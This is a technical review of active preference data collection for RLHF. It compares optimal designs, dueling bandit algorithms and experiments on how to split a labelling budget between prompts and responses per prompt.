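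They also prove that the developer needs to see the whole pool of prompts before choosing any pairs. If the developer has to choose a pair for each prompt before seeing the next, then for any method there is a sequence of prompts on which the regret does not approach zero.

### What uniform sampling can miss

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove what sounds like a stronger result, that uniform sampling can leave the policy wrong by a fixed amount. Their proof uses N prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and far fewer than N labels. On all but one prompt, the better response scores 1 higher on the first feature and the same on the second. On the remaining prompt, it scores 0.5 lower on the first feature and 0.87 higher on the second. Under the true feature weights, the better response leads by the same margin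 on every prompt.

With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the developer never samples the unusual prompt and that every label favours the better response. The fitted reward then puts all its weight on the first feature and gets the unusual prompt wrong. The policy loses 9.2 points of reward on that prompt, a gap at which annotators would pick the better response 99.99% of the time.

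This failure is real, but it affects one prompt in 10,000. Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt, so the other 9,999 don't affect its score. They also note that the problem becomes trivial once the developer has enough budget to label every prompt. The theorem gives developers good reason to look for unusual prompts when mistakes on them would be serious, but it doesn't show that uniform sampling does badly for the average user.

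Their alternative, APO, sends annotators the pair whose margin is most uncertain under the current estimate, then updates the estimate and repeats. The worst-prompt loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. They tested a batched version on small models from before 2025, with other models standing in for people:

- For film reviews written by GPT-2, a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. A reward model trained on 250 chosen pairs from a pool of 5,000 was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. A policy built from 500 chosen pairs beat one built from 2,000 random pairs 60% of the time.
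- For dialogue, they used Gemma 2B and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset, a public collection of people's choices between two assistant responses. A Mistral-7B reward model served as the true reward. With 2,000 labels each, the APO policy again won 60% of the time.

In the dialogue test, Das and colleagues filled more than half of the 8,000-pair pool with near ties so that careful selection would matter. Careful selection would probably help less with a more ordinary pool.

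### Pairs whose winner is still in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D- and G-optimal designs shrink uncertainty everywhere, including where it no longer matters. Suppose the developer is confident that one pair's margin lies between 1 and 5 and another's between −0.2 and 0.3. A G-optimal rule would favour the first pair because its range is much wider, even though its winner is already clear and only the second pair needs more labels.

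They therefore divide the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its margin. Their objective is to allocate labels so as to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

standard error of the estimated margin / |true margin|

The true margins are unknown, so their algorithm estimates them, drops the pairs whose winner is clear, and designs the next batch for the rest. It ends up with a reward model that picks the right winner for every pair in the pool, at any confidence level the developer chooses. The main term in the number of labels it needs is the square of the smallest achievable ratio. Ignoring logarithms and numerical constants, no method can improve on that term by more than a factor that depends on the largest margin. This factor is about 1.4 if annotators agree at most 90% of the time on any pair, and about 13 if they agree up to 99%.

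Zhao and Jun show the advantage by analysing d pairs that each test a separate feature. One pair has a small margin ε, and the rest have a margin of 1. A method based on G-optimality keeps labelling every pair until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. A rule that stops labelling each pair once it is settled takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the first method takes 10,000 labels and the second takes 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

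But nearly all of those 10,000 labels go to settling one pair on which annotators split 52.5% to 47.5%. As with selective relabelling, that is a lot of labels for a near-tie, and if the developer ignored the pair, both methods would need about 100. Requiring the right winner for every pair means that the closest pairs need the most labels, because halving a margin quadruples the number needed. Scheid and colleagues' regret, by contrast, gives close pairs little weight, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses barely increases it.

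Zhao and Jun defend their target by arguing that a reward model must do more than identify the best response, because one that can't distinguish the second-best from the third-best gives the policy poor guidance. This is a good argument for ranking all the responses, but a weaker one for ranking near ties.

The guarantee also requires a large, fixed number of labels for the algorithm's warm-up phase. For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features, the size used in the paper's simulation, the formula gives more than four million labels. The simulation used a practical version that needs only 75.

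For real data they propose a simpler rule, which is to label the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated margin|

They tested the rule on the human labels already recorded in the HH dataset, training only a linear reward on frozen features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They drew labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Rewards trained on the pairs the rule chose predicted human choices on new pairs better than those trained using random sampling, APO, D-optimal design or two other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly but nearly caught up, as one would expect if the early estimates of closeness were poor.

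Zhao and Jun also used the rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Their rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three budgets, but the gains over D-optimal design were smaller than those over most of the others, and some confidence intervals included zero.

In the simulation, choosing the closest pairs did far worse than any other method. Zhao and Jun built 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs were close because their responses barely differed in any feature. A label on an easy pair gave at least 35 times as much information, by the information formula, as a label on a hard one. The feature differences in the hard pairs also pointed in much the same direction, so labelling them left most of the weights uncertain. The larger budget of 20,000 labels allowed 200 per pair, far more than any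 developer would buy, but the reason for the failure applies to small budgets too. Experiments that train whole language models are a better guide to how often near ties are worth choosing in practice.

### Choosing pairs for the final policy

A developer ultimately cares about the policy, so an error in a weight matters only if it changes which responses the policy produces. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, account for this when choosing pairs. Since generating responses is usually cheap, they propose generating many for each prompt, instead of the usual two, and labelling only the most useful pairs. Eight responses, for example, give 28 pairs to choose from.

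The analysis uses two matrices. The first, Σ, is the average of zzᵀ over the pairs the developer labels, up to a scaling factor, and measures how much information the labels give about each weight. The second, I, measures how much the policy's behaviour changes when a weight changes. When the policy's preferences depend on a weighted sum of features, I measures how much those features vary among the policy's responses to the same prompt. For example, an error in the weight on politeness does no harm if every response is equally polite.

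Han and colleagues measure the loss as the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one, counting both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With n labels and DPO training, they prove that the loss is at most

(C/n) × trace(I Σ⁻¹)

where C is a constant and the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. They also prove that no training method using the same pairs can do better, on average over the plausible weights, than

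(β/2n) × trace(I Σ⁻¹)

where β is the strength of the drift penalty. Because the same trace appears in both bounds, it is a natural quantity to minimise when choosing pairs. If the features don't overlap, the trace is a sum with one term per feature, namely its importance to the policy divided by the information about it. In the example with 1,000 prompts, minimising it leads to the 31 labels on the odd pair, provided that responses vary equally on all prompts.

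The trace depends on the final policy, which the developer doesn't have yet. Han and colleagues show that the developer can use the starting model instead and lose little, as long as training doesn't move the policy far. The developer can then choose every pair before any labelling starts, which suits a vendor contract with a single large delivery.

The upper bound holds only once the number of labels exceeds a threshold that grows roughly in proportion to the number of trainable parameters. Collecting that many labels is feasible for a linear model with a few dozen features but not for a language model with billions of parameters, so for language models the theory only suggests a rule to try.

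In simulations that fit the theory, with 12 features and 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, the rule's loss was 4–44% smaller than Dope's, depending on the budget. It was 58–61% smaller than the loss from a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, which selects pairs using a reward estimated from the language model itself. Pairing the responses that the starting model was most likely to produce did badly in the simulations, and in the simplest one it hardly improved with more labels. This method is quite similar to labeling the first two responses the model generates, as a developer might do.

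Han and colleagues then trained real language models, although old and small ones, without collecting any new human labels:

| | IMDb film reviews: choosing prompts | IMDb film reviews: choosing responses | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2-large | GPT-2-large | Pythia-2.8B |
| Pool | 1,000 prompts, one pair each | 175 prompts, 28 pairs each | 160,800 pairs with human labels |
| Pairs used for training | 175 | 175, one per prompt | 80,400 or 96,480 |
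| Alternative | First 175 pairs | First two responses to each prompt | First pairs in the dataset |
| Evaluation | Sentiment classifier | Sentiment classifier | GPT-4.1 |

In both IMDb tests, policies trained on the chosen pairs produced more positive reviews for the same amount of drift. Han and colleagues repeated the first test 30 times and the second 80 times with fresh pools, so the result is unlikely to be luck. On HH, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's responses to 500 test prompts with the responses people preferred in the dataset. The policy trained on chosen pairs had the higher win rate at both budgets and at all three levels of randomness in generation.

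The IMDb test on choosing responses is the closest to the original proposal, because it holds the number of prompts and labels fixed and changes only which responses are compared. The HH test is much weaker evidence. Each prompt there came with a single pair, so there were no extra responses to choose from. The first half of a dataset may also differ from a random half. Most importantly, Han and colleagues had first trained the starting model on the preferred response from every pair in the training data, and they computed the selection rule's features from that model. Both the policy and the rule therefore depended on all 160,800 human labels. The result shows that some labelled pairs are better training material than others, but not that a developer could have bought half as many labels.

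### Fixed features, one reward and equal costs

All these designs need features that stay the same while labels come in, which is why Zhao and Jun froze the language model. In most real reward models the features change, and a set of pairs that covered the old features well may cover the new ones badly.

Missing features are a bigger problem. An optimal design can concentrate on a small set of pairs that are extreme in the features it includes. If people also care about something those features don't capture, such as whether a joke is funny, the chosen pairs may never test it, and the developer won't know. Extreme pairs can also be useless, for example because one response is in the wrong language. Uniform sampling wastes labels on familiar cases, but it is more likely to reveal something the features miss. A developer could spend most of the budget on designed pairs and the rest on random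 ones to check for missing features.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, test the assumption that every label reflects the same reward. They study budgets that combine human labels with cheap labels from an AI judge whose tastes differ from people's. Suppose the judge likes long responses more than people do, and that the more helpful response in a pair is usually the longer one. When the judge picks it, the developer can't tell which quality earned the vote. In the simplest case, with one feature that people care about, one source of bias and no human labels on the side, the information that remains is

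(apparent information) × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two differences across the labelled pairs. If r is 0.8, only 36% of the apparent information is about human preferences. A standard design would still count all of it, and could favour exactly the pairs where helpfulness and length go together.

Checking the judge against human labels beforehand doesn't fully solve this, because the judge's errors may cancel out over ordinary pairs but not over an unusual set selected by the developer. Du and colleagues instead choose pairs by the information that remains after allowing for the bias, weighted by its effect on the policy. They tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' responses, with 17 AI judges and 15 budgets. Compared with a design that counts all the apparent information, their method reduced an estimate of the policy's regret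 by 29.1% on average. However, the developer has to learn what the bias looks like from earlier human and AI labels, and Du and colleagues show that errors in this step can make their method worse than the simpler design. Human annotators who share a bias would presumably cause the same problem, and it would be harder to correct without a more trusted group to compare them with.

These designs count labels and ignore how long each one takes. In principle, the developer can easily correct this by dividing each comparison's information by its price or judging time, then running the same calculation on a budget of money or minutes. A pair that scores 0.36 but takes 12 minutes to judge provides 0.03 per minute, while a pair that scores 0.25 and takes 4 minutes provides about 0.06. The correction could change the choice of pairs considerably if length is one of the features, because a design that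 ignores judging time may favour pairs with one very long response.

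## Dueling bandit theory and the value of adapting between rounds

Many optimal designs fix the pairs before any labels arrive. A developer who buys labels in several rounds can use the early ones to decide what to label next, and can sample new responses from an improved policy. Dueling bandit theory studies how much this flexibility helps.

### From search engines to prompts

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler has to learn which machine pays best while losing money on the others. Yue and Joachims proposed the dueling version for search engines in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. Users' clicks can show which of two rankings they prefer, but not how good either one is.

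Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009), in *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied a version with K options, in which the algorithm may also compare an option with itself. Let ε(i) be the amount by which the best option's chance of beating option i exceeds one half. Comparing i with j then adds

[ε(i) + ε(j)] / 2

to the regret, which is the total cost of not using the best option every time. Comparing the best option with itself adds nothing.

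In a contextual dueling bandit, the prompt is the context and the options are the possible responses to it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes this setup for language models, where a prompt arrives at random, the algorithm picks two responses, and it receives a label. The setup in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) is closer to the developer's budget problem, because the algorithm also picks the prompt and is scored only on the policy trained on the labels.

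### Regret and query complexity

Regret is a sensible measure for a search engine, because real users see every comparison. A paid annotator loses nothing by reading a poor response. Developers therefore care more about the final policy and about query complexity, which is the number of labels an algorithm requests.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, people prefer the better one 60% of the time, and 10,000 users will send the prompt. The developer shows both responses to the first users, collects their labels, and then shows everyone else the winner.

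| Labels | Chance of choosing the worse response | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 187 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 12 |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 500 |

Twenty labels cost little, but they often lead the developer to choose the wrong response permanently. With 10,000 labels the choice is almost certainly right, but every user has had to read the worse response. An algorithm could also find the better response after 200 labels and then keep paying people to compare that response with itself. Its regret would stay at about 12 while it bought 9,800 useless labels.

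However, low regret does imply a good policy. If the total regret over T steps is G, a policy picked at random from those steps has an average regret of G/T.

### Asking only when uncertain

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, limit regret and labels together. Their algorithm, APPO, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It handles each new prompt as follows:

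1. Estimate the weights from the labels bought so far.
2. Pick a baseline response at random.
3. Score every response by its estimated margin over the baseline, plus a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of that margin. Take the response with the highest score.
4. If the uncertainty for this pair is below a threshold, use the pair without buying a label and leave the policy unchanged.
5. Otherwise, draw a response from the current policy and buy a label comparing it with the baseline. Then make high-scoring responses more likely.

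The uncertainty is low when earlier labelled pairs differed in the same features, so APPO skips pairs whose labels would add little.

Let Δ be the smallest amount by which any response that isn't the best falls short of the best one, across all prompts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Ji and colleagues prove that

- total regret is at most d²/Δ
- the number of labels is at most d²/Δ²

Neither limit grows with the number of prompts or the number of possible responses. If the threshold were zero, APPO's regret over T prompts would still be only of order d√T, but it would request T labels, one for every prompt.

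The limits are less useful than they look. With 128 features and Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is about 1.6 million labels. For open-ended prompts, a model can nearly always write a second response almost as good as the best, so Δ is practically zero and the limit is meaningless. Setting APPO's threshold also requires knowing Δ. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but each trial could need its own labels.

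For language models, Ji and colleagues built a simpler method, ADPO, on top of DPO. It collects a label when the model's predicted margin is small, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction of the winner. A small predicted margin differs from the uncertainty in APPO, because the margin can also be small when there is good evidence that two responses are equally good. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover ADPO.

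The paper's experiment used Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, and a dataset of about 62,000 pairs. The paper describes the labels as human, but the dataset appears to be UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4.

| Training | Labels | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
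| ADPO without the model's own predictions | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

ADPO scored slightly higher than full DPO with 52% of the labels. But ordinary DPO did almost as well after 35,700 labels as after 62,000, so a developer could have got most of the reduction in labels by stopping early. ADPO's lead came from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five, its average was about 0.3 points below full DPO's.

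Choosing pairs did not help on its own. Without the model's own predictions as extra training data, ADPO scored lower than DPO did with fewer labels. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer ADPO's responses.

### Optimism and Thompson sampling

The bonus in APPO is an example of optimism, which means choosing as if uncertain options were as good as they plausibly could be. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and response B has an estimated reward of 1.5 with a standard error of 1.0. An algorithm that compares only the estimates always picks A. An optimistic algorithm that adds one standard error to each estimate picks B, because 2.5 is higher than 2.2. The policy improves if B is that good, and otherwise the algorithm learns from the labels that it isn't and the bonus shrinks.

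Thompson sampling uses randomness instead of a bonus. The algorithm draws one reward function at random from those that fit the labels, favoring the more plausible ones, and picks the best response under that function. If the errors in the example are independent and normally distributed, it picks B about 31% of the time.

In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) prove that a version of Thompson sampling has regret of order √T for a broad class of models. They also find that pairing a response from a newer policy with one from an older policy balances trying new things against using what the algorithm has already learned.

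### Good responses that the policy never tries

A simpler approach is to sample both responses from the current policy, label them, update the policy and repeat. Researchers call this online DPO when the update uses DPO. It keeps the data on-policy, but explores only through the policy's own randomness.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail. Their example has two possible responses and a starting model that almost never produces the better one. Annotators can't prefer a response they never see. With a probability that stays above a fixed level, every policy that online DPO produces falls at least 1/8 short of the best one for the first

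½ × exp(1/(8β))

comparisons, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. If β is 0.01, that is about 134,000 comparisons. If β is 0.02, it is only about 260. Both values are realistic, since Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best settings for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. But the effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so the formula can't give a figure for a real project.

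The example also leaves out generalisation. If a real policy learns from other prompts that people like worked examples, it may start producing them on a prompt where it never did before.

Xie and colleagues propose XPO, a version of online DPO that pairs a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. It also adds a term to the training objective that makes the starting model's responses less likely, which leaves more probability for unusual ones. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, even when the starting model rarely produces good responses. Its size depends instead on whether a single mix of responses could cover everything the candidate policies might produce.

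Xie and colleagues tested XPO over three rounds on a model based on Llama-3-8B (2024), with a preference model as the annotator. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the extra term. They warn that repeated training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be noise.

### Choosing an informative opponent

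Optimism can also lead an algorithm to make the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan show this for VPO, a method that draws both responses from an optimistic policy. In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. If the first pair contains the two poor responses, VPO has no data on how either compares with the good one, so its optimistic policy favours both. It then keeps comparing them with each other, which provides no information about the good response.

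VPO's policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the best policy for up to ½ × exp(r/β) comparisons, where r is the largest reward that VPO considers possible. If r/β is 10, that is about 11,000 comparisons.

XPO avoids this problem by drawing one response from the starting model, but Li and Yan show that this can fail too. Suppose the starting model nearly always gives a response worth 0, and the two alternatives are worth 8 and 10. Annotators would prefer them to the poor response 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so telling them apart this way would take thousands of labels. Comparing them directly would take far fewer, because annotators would pick the better one 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove only a small loss, of at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64, but it can last for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the reward scale.

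The solution is to compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, so the opponent improves as training goes on. For small β, the bound on regret grows only slightly faster than √T and no longer depends exponentially on any parameter. But the proof covers a setting without prompts, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound is useless for estimating how many labels it needs.

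*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why earlier bounds grow so quickly with the reward scale. When two responses differ greatly in reward, nearly everyone prefers the same one, so a tiny error in the predicted win rate can mean a huge error in reward. XPO's bound on the shortfall includes the factor exp(2R), where R is the range of possible rewards. If the best response would beat the worst 99% of the time, R is 4.6 and the factor is about 9,800. Because the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, the labels needed to guarantee a given shortfall increase by the square of that factor, or about 96 million times.

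The SE-POPO algorithm trains against a fixed opponent for a stretch, replaces the opponent with the policy it has just learned, and repeats this about R times. Even when the opponent is poor, each stretch improves the policy by a roughly constant amount, so the opponent eventually becomes good enough for its comparisons with the best responses to be informative. SE-POPO also applies optimism to win rates rather than rewards. The number of labels in its guarantee grows as R⁷, which is about 43,000 when R is 4.6. Other factors multiply both figures, so neither is a forecast, but the improvement is very large. The main proof assumes that win rates are a weighted sum of known features.

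Chen and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model over three rounds, with a reward model as the annotator. When the same reward model judged responses to new prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO without an exploration bonus. In a test that changed only the choice of opponent, policies trained for three rounds on pairs from the current policy had a win rate of 91.2%, against 89.4% when one response in each pair came from the starting model. These differences are far smaller than the exponential gaps in the theory.

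### How many rounds are enough

Most of these theorems assume the algorithm can update after every label, which is impractical for an annotation team. In *Batched Dueling Bandits*, Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022) study algorithms limited to B rounds. In each round, the algorithm chooses a batch of comparisons and then receives all the labels at once.

Their simplest algorithm compares every remaining pair of options about T^(r/B) times in round r, where T is the total number of comparisons. It then drops any option that has clearly lost to another. If one option beats each of the others more than half the time, the expected regret is at most

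3K × T^(1/B) × log(6TK²B) × (the sum of 1/ε(j) over all options worse than the best)

They also prove that no algorithm with B rounds can guarantee regret below the order of

K × T^(1/B) / (B² × ε_min)

where ε_min is the smallest of those gaps. The number of rounds matters mainly through T^(1/B). For 100,000 comparisons, the factors are:

| Rounds | T^(1/B), from the upper limit | T^(1/B)/B², from the lower limit |
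|---|---|---|
| 2 | 316 | 79 |
| 3 | 46 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 0.02 |

Going from two rounds to five cuts the upper factor by 97%, while going from five to twelve cuts it by less than 75%. Two rounds perform poorly under both limits. Beyond about four rounds, the limits are too far apart to show how much an extra round helps.

With about log T rounds, or 12 in this example, the regret nearly matches that of algorithms that adapt after every comparison. A second paper by the same researchers, *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022), comes closer still. For fixed gaps between the options, its algorithm has regret of order K² log² K + K log T in order log T rounds, compared with K log T for the best fully adaptive method. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee regret of K/ε_min times a power of log T if the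 number of rounds is of lower order than log T / log log T, which is about 5 for 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

These results are about regret, so they overstate how much a developer gains from extra rounds. In the example with two responses, collecting 10,000 labels in a single round led to a regret of 500 but almost certainly identified the better response. Scheid and colleagues showed that one well-designed round can achieve the best possible worst-case rate if the responses are fixed in advance and only the final choice matters. Extra rounds are still useful because they let a developer stop labelling pairs whose winner is clear, and collect labels on responses that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

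The theory suggests making the early rounds small. With 100,000 comparisons and five rounds, each surviving pair gets 10 comparisons in the first round, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, as long as the budget lasts. Small early rounds make sense because the developer knows least when choosing the first batch. Five equal rounds would use a fifth of the budget before the developer learned anything.

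The exact numbers don't apply to language models, because the theorems cover a small set of options and no prompts. If a developer treated each prompt as a separate problem with eight responses, the first of five rounds would take 280 labels for every prompt. A reward model that generalises across prompts needs far fewer labels, but the theorems don't show how many rounds it needs. The closest result is for numerical scores instead of comparisons. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites algorithms that achieve regret of order √T with about d log T policy changes. With 128 features (d) and 100,000 steps (T), that is nearly 1,500 changes.

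These models also include no penalty for delay, so an extra round never hurts. In practice, labelling, training and sampling take time in every round. For 100,000 comparisons, a sixth round lowers T^(1/B) from 10 to 6.8, whereas a twelfth lowers it only from 2.8 to 2.6. Even a modest penalty for delay would therefore make a developer stop well short of 12 rounds. The vendor contract that Lambert describes, with six weekly deliveries, would allow six rounds at most, and only if the team could retrain the model within days.

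### Starting from an existing dataset

Many developers already have labels from an earlier model or can download a public dataset. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines these offline labels with new ones. At each step, its algorithm, HPO, trains on all the new labels so far plus a random sample of the old ones, and uses the same kind of exploration term as XPO.

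For a reward with d known features, they prove that there are problems on which no method can do better than a shortfall of order d/√n, whether it uses n old labels or n new ones. With T new labels on top of the old data, HPO's shortfall is at most of order

R × exp(2R) × √(d × h / T)

where h is the number of independent feature directions that the old data covers poorly. If the old pairs cover 90 of 100 directions well, h is 10, and the number of new labels in the bound falls by a factor of ten. The old responses don't even have to be good, as long as they differ in the right features.

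Bose and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of data is provably better than using either alone. This is true for large enough d, but only HPO's bound includes the factor R × exp(2R). Even if R is 1, the factor is 7.4, which multiplies the number of labels by 55. Even ignoring the other constants, the proof shows an advantage only if the old data leaves fewer than one direction in 55 poorly covered.

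The simulation of HPO is more encouraging. It had 500 possible responses, 100 features and labels generated from a known reward. Offline methods did poorly with 500 old pairs sampled from the starting policy. HPO combined those pairs with new labels and got closer to the best policy than purely online methods did with the same total number of labels. Its advantage would have been larger if the old labels had been free. However, the simulation's features never changed, so the old labels stayed equally relevant throughout. In language model training, labels on an old model's mistakes may become less useful once the new model stops making them.

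## Experiments on more prompts versus more responses per prompt

Under the nested sampling rule, the best number of comparisons per prompt depends on costs and variances that developers rarely know. They can test the choice more directly by splitting the same budget in different ways, training a model on each split and comparing the results. Experiments of this kind are mostly from 2024. They use small models and rely on reward models or answer checking instead of human annotators, and two of them reach opposite conclusions.

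### Two studies that disagree

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added two responses to the two already given for each prompt in the HH dataset. The new ones came from Curie, an early OpenAI model, and Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. A reward model then ranked all the responses, and its rankings replaced the original human labels. A second reward model scored the trained models' responses to test prompts.

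They tried two training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the top-ranked response and ignores the rest. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) teaches the model both to copy the top response and to make each response more likely than all those ranked below it.

The first three columns of scores below each use 48,000 ranked responses. The last uses only 12,000.

| Model and training | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses | 3,000 prompts, 4 responses |
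|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 | 54.19 |
| OPT-1.3B, fine-tuning | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 | 53.03 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 | 55.35 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 | 56.14 |

Song and colleagues also ran the experiment with an eighth of the budget, and scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately for OPT with PRO. Four responses per prompt beat two in all 12 of their equal-budget comparisons. LLaMA models trained on longer rankings also did better in GPT-4's comparisons of their outputs.

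The LLaMA scores are noisy because each comes from a single training run. With PRO and four responses per prompt, the score was 57.50 for 12,000 prompts, 56.42 for 16,000 and 57.26 for 24,000. Extra prompts probably didn't make the model worse, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, came to the opposite conclusion after training reward models on 11,000 maths questions. Each solution was labelled correct or incorrect, so nobody had to compare solutions. In one series they used every question and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the full set. With 55,000 labelled solutions, for example, they could use 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions or 40 to each of 1,375.

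The reward models then had to pick the best of 4 or 64 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem test set. For the same amount of data, more questions consistently beat more solutions per question, and the gap was wider when the reward model chose among 64. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly as Hou and colleagues added questions.

The same paper recommends sampling four or eight responses per prompt during reinforcement learning, but that advice is about computing and not annotation.

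### Explaining the disagreement

Song and colleagues count responses, which understates the work in long rankings if annotators compare pairs. Sorting four responses takes at least 4.67 pairwise comparisons on average, so 12,000 rankings would take about 56,000 comparisons, against 24,000 for the plan with two responses. Counting comparisons wouldn't reverse the result, though. Ranking four responses on only 3,000 prompts takes about 14,000 comparisons, and in every row of the table this did slightly or clearly better than 24,000 prompts with two responses. In the maths study, every solution has its own label, so counting solutions or labels gives the same total.

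The fine-tuning results may explain the surprising finding that 3,000 prompts could beat 24,000. Fine-tuning doesn't use the lower-ranked responses, yet it gained about as much from longer rankings as PRO did. Going from two responses per prompt to four on the same budget added 2.4 points for OPT and 1.5 for LLaMA with fine-tuning, compared with 1.5 and 2.3 with PRO. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from having a better response to copy. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, especially when the two added responses come from different models. A reward model for maths doesn't learn by copying solutions, so it can't benefit this way.

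PRO also had the advantage of using the size of the gaps between the reward model's scores, which human rankings wouldn't provide, as well as the order of the responses.

The two studies also cover different ranges. Song and colleagues compared two, three and four responses per prompt, while Hou and colleagues compared 5 to 20 solutions with 40. In the nested formula, going from two responses to four removes a quarter of the variance within prompts, while going from 20 to 40 removes only a fortieth. It's quite possible that four responses are better than two and that 40 are far too many.

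### From 2 to 128 responses per prompt

Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, covered more of this range with a single method. A version of Mistral-7B generated the responses, and a reward model scored them in place of the annotator. Jinnai and Honda paired each prompt's best response with its worst, then trained the same Mistral model on these pairs with DPO. When they doubled the number of responses per prompt, they halved the number of prompts to keep the number of scored responses constant.

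The table gives the trained model's win rate against the starting model, in per cent. The two figures come from the reward models Eurus and PairRM, acting as judges, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Responses per prompt | Share of prompts used | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 57.1 / 55.5 | 61.5 / 60.7 | 68.3 / 67.5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 58.2 / 56.6 | 62.1 / 59.7 | 69.4 / 67.7 |
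| 8 | 1/4 | 58.0 / 56.0 | 63.0 / 60.5 | 64.2 / 64.5 |
| 128 | 1/64 | 52.9 / 50.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

Four responses per prompt did about as well as two. On AlpacaFarm, four were about a point ahead, but a small change in how Mistral sampled its two responses closed most of that gap. With 128 responses per prompt, the model barely improved on its starting point because the budget covered too few prompts. Scoring 128 responses to every AlpacaFarm prompt gave the best results of all, 67.3% and 64.2%, so long lists aren't harmful in themselves, but this took 64 times the feedback budget.

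Longer lists would look worse if the budget counted comparisons rather than responses. Finding the best and worst of four responses takes four comparisons, and finding them among eight takes ten. A budget of one comparison per prompt would therefore cover only a quarter of the prompts with four responses each, or a tenth with eight. Jinnai and Honda acknowledge that counting every response equally against the budget favours long lists.

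These results help narrow down why the first two studies disagree. Jinnai and Honda also used a reward model as the annotator, but they saw little or no gain when they went from two responses to four, so reward model labels alone can't explain Song and colleagues' result. Unlike Song and colleagues, they took all their responses from one model. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of response pairs, suggests that sampling from a single model limits how varied the responses can be, and therefore how much extra ones can help. Its own test is too small to settle this. When the pool grew from five responses to eight, the trained model's score on a chat benchmark rose by about one point.

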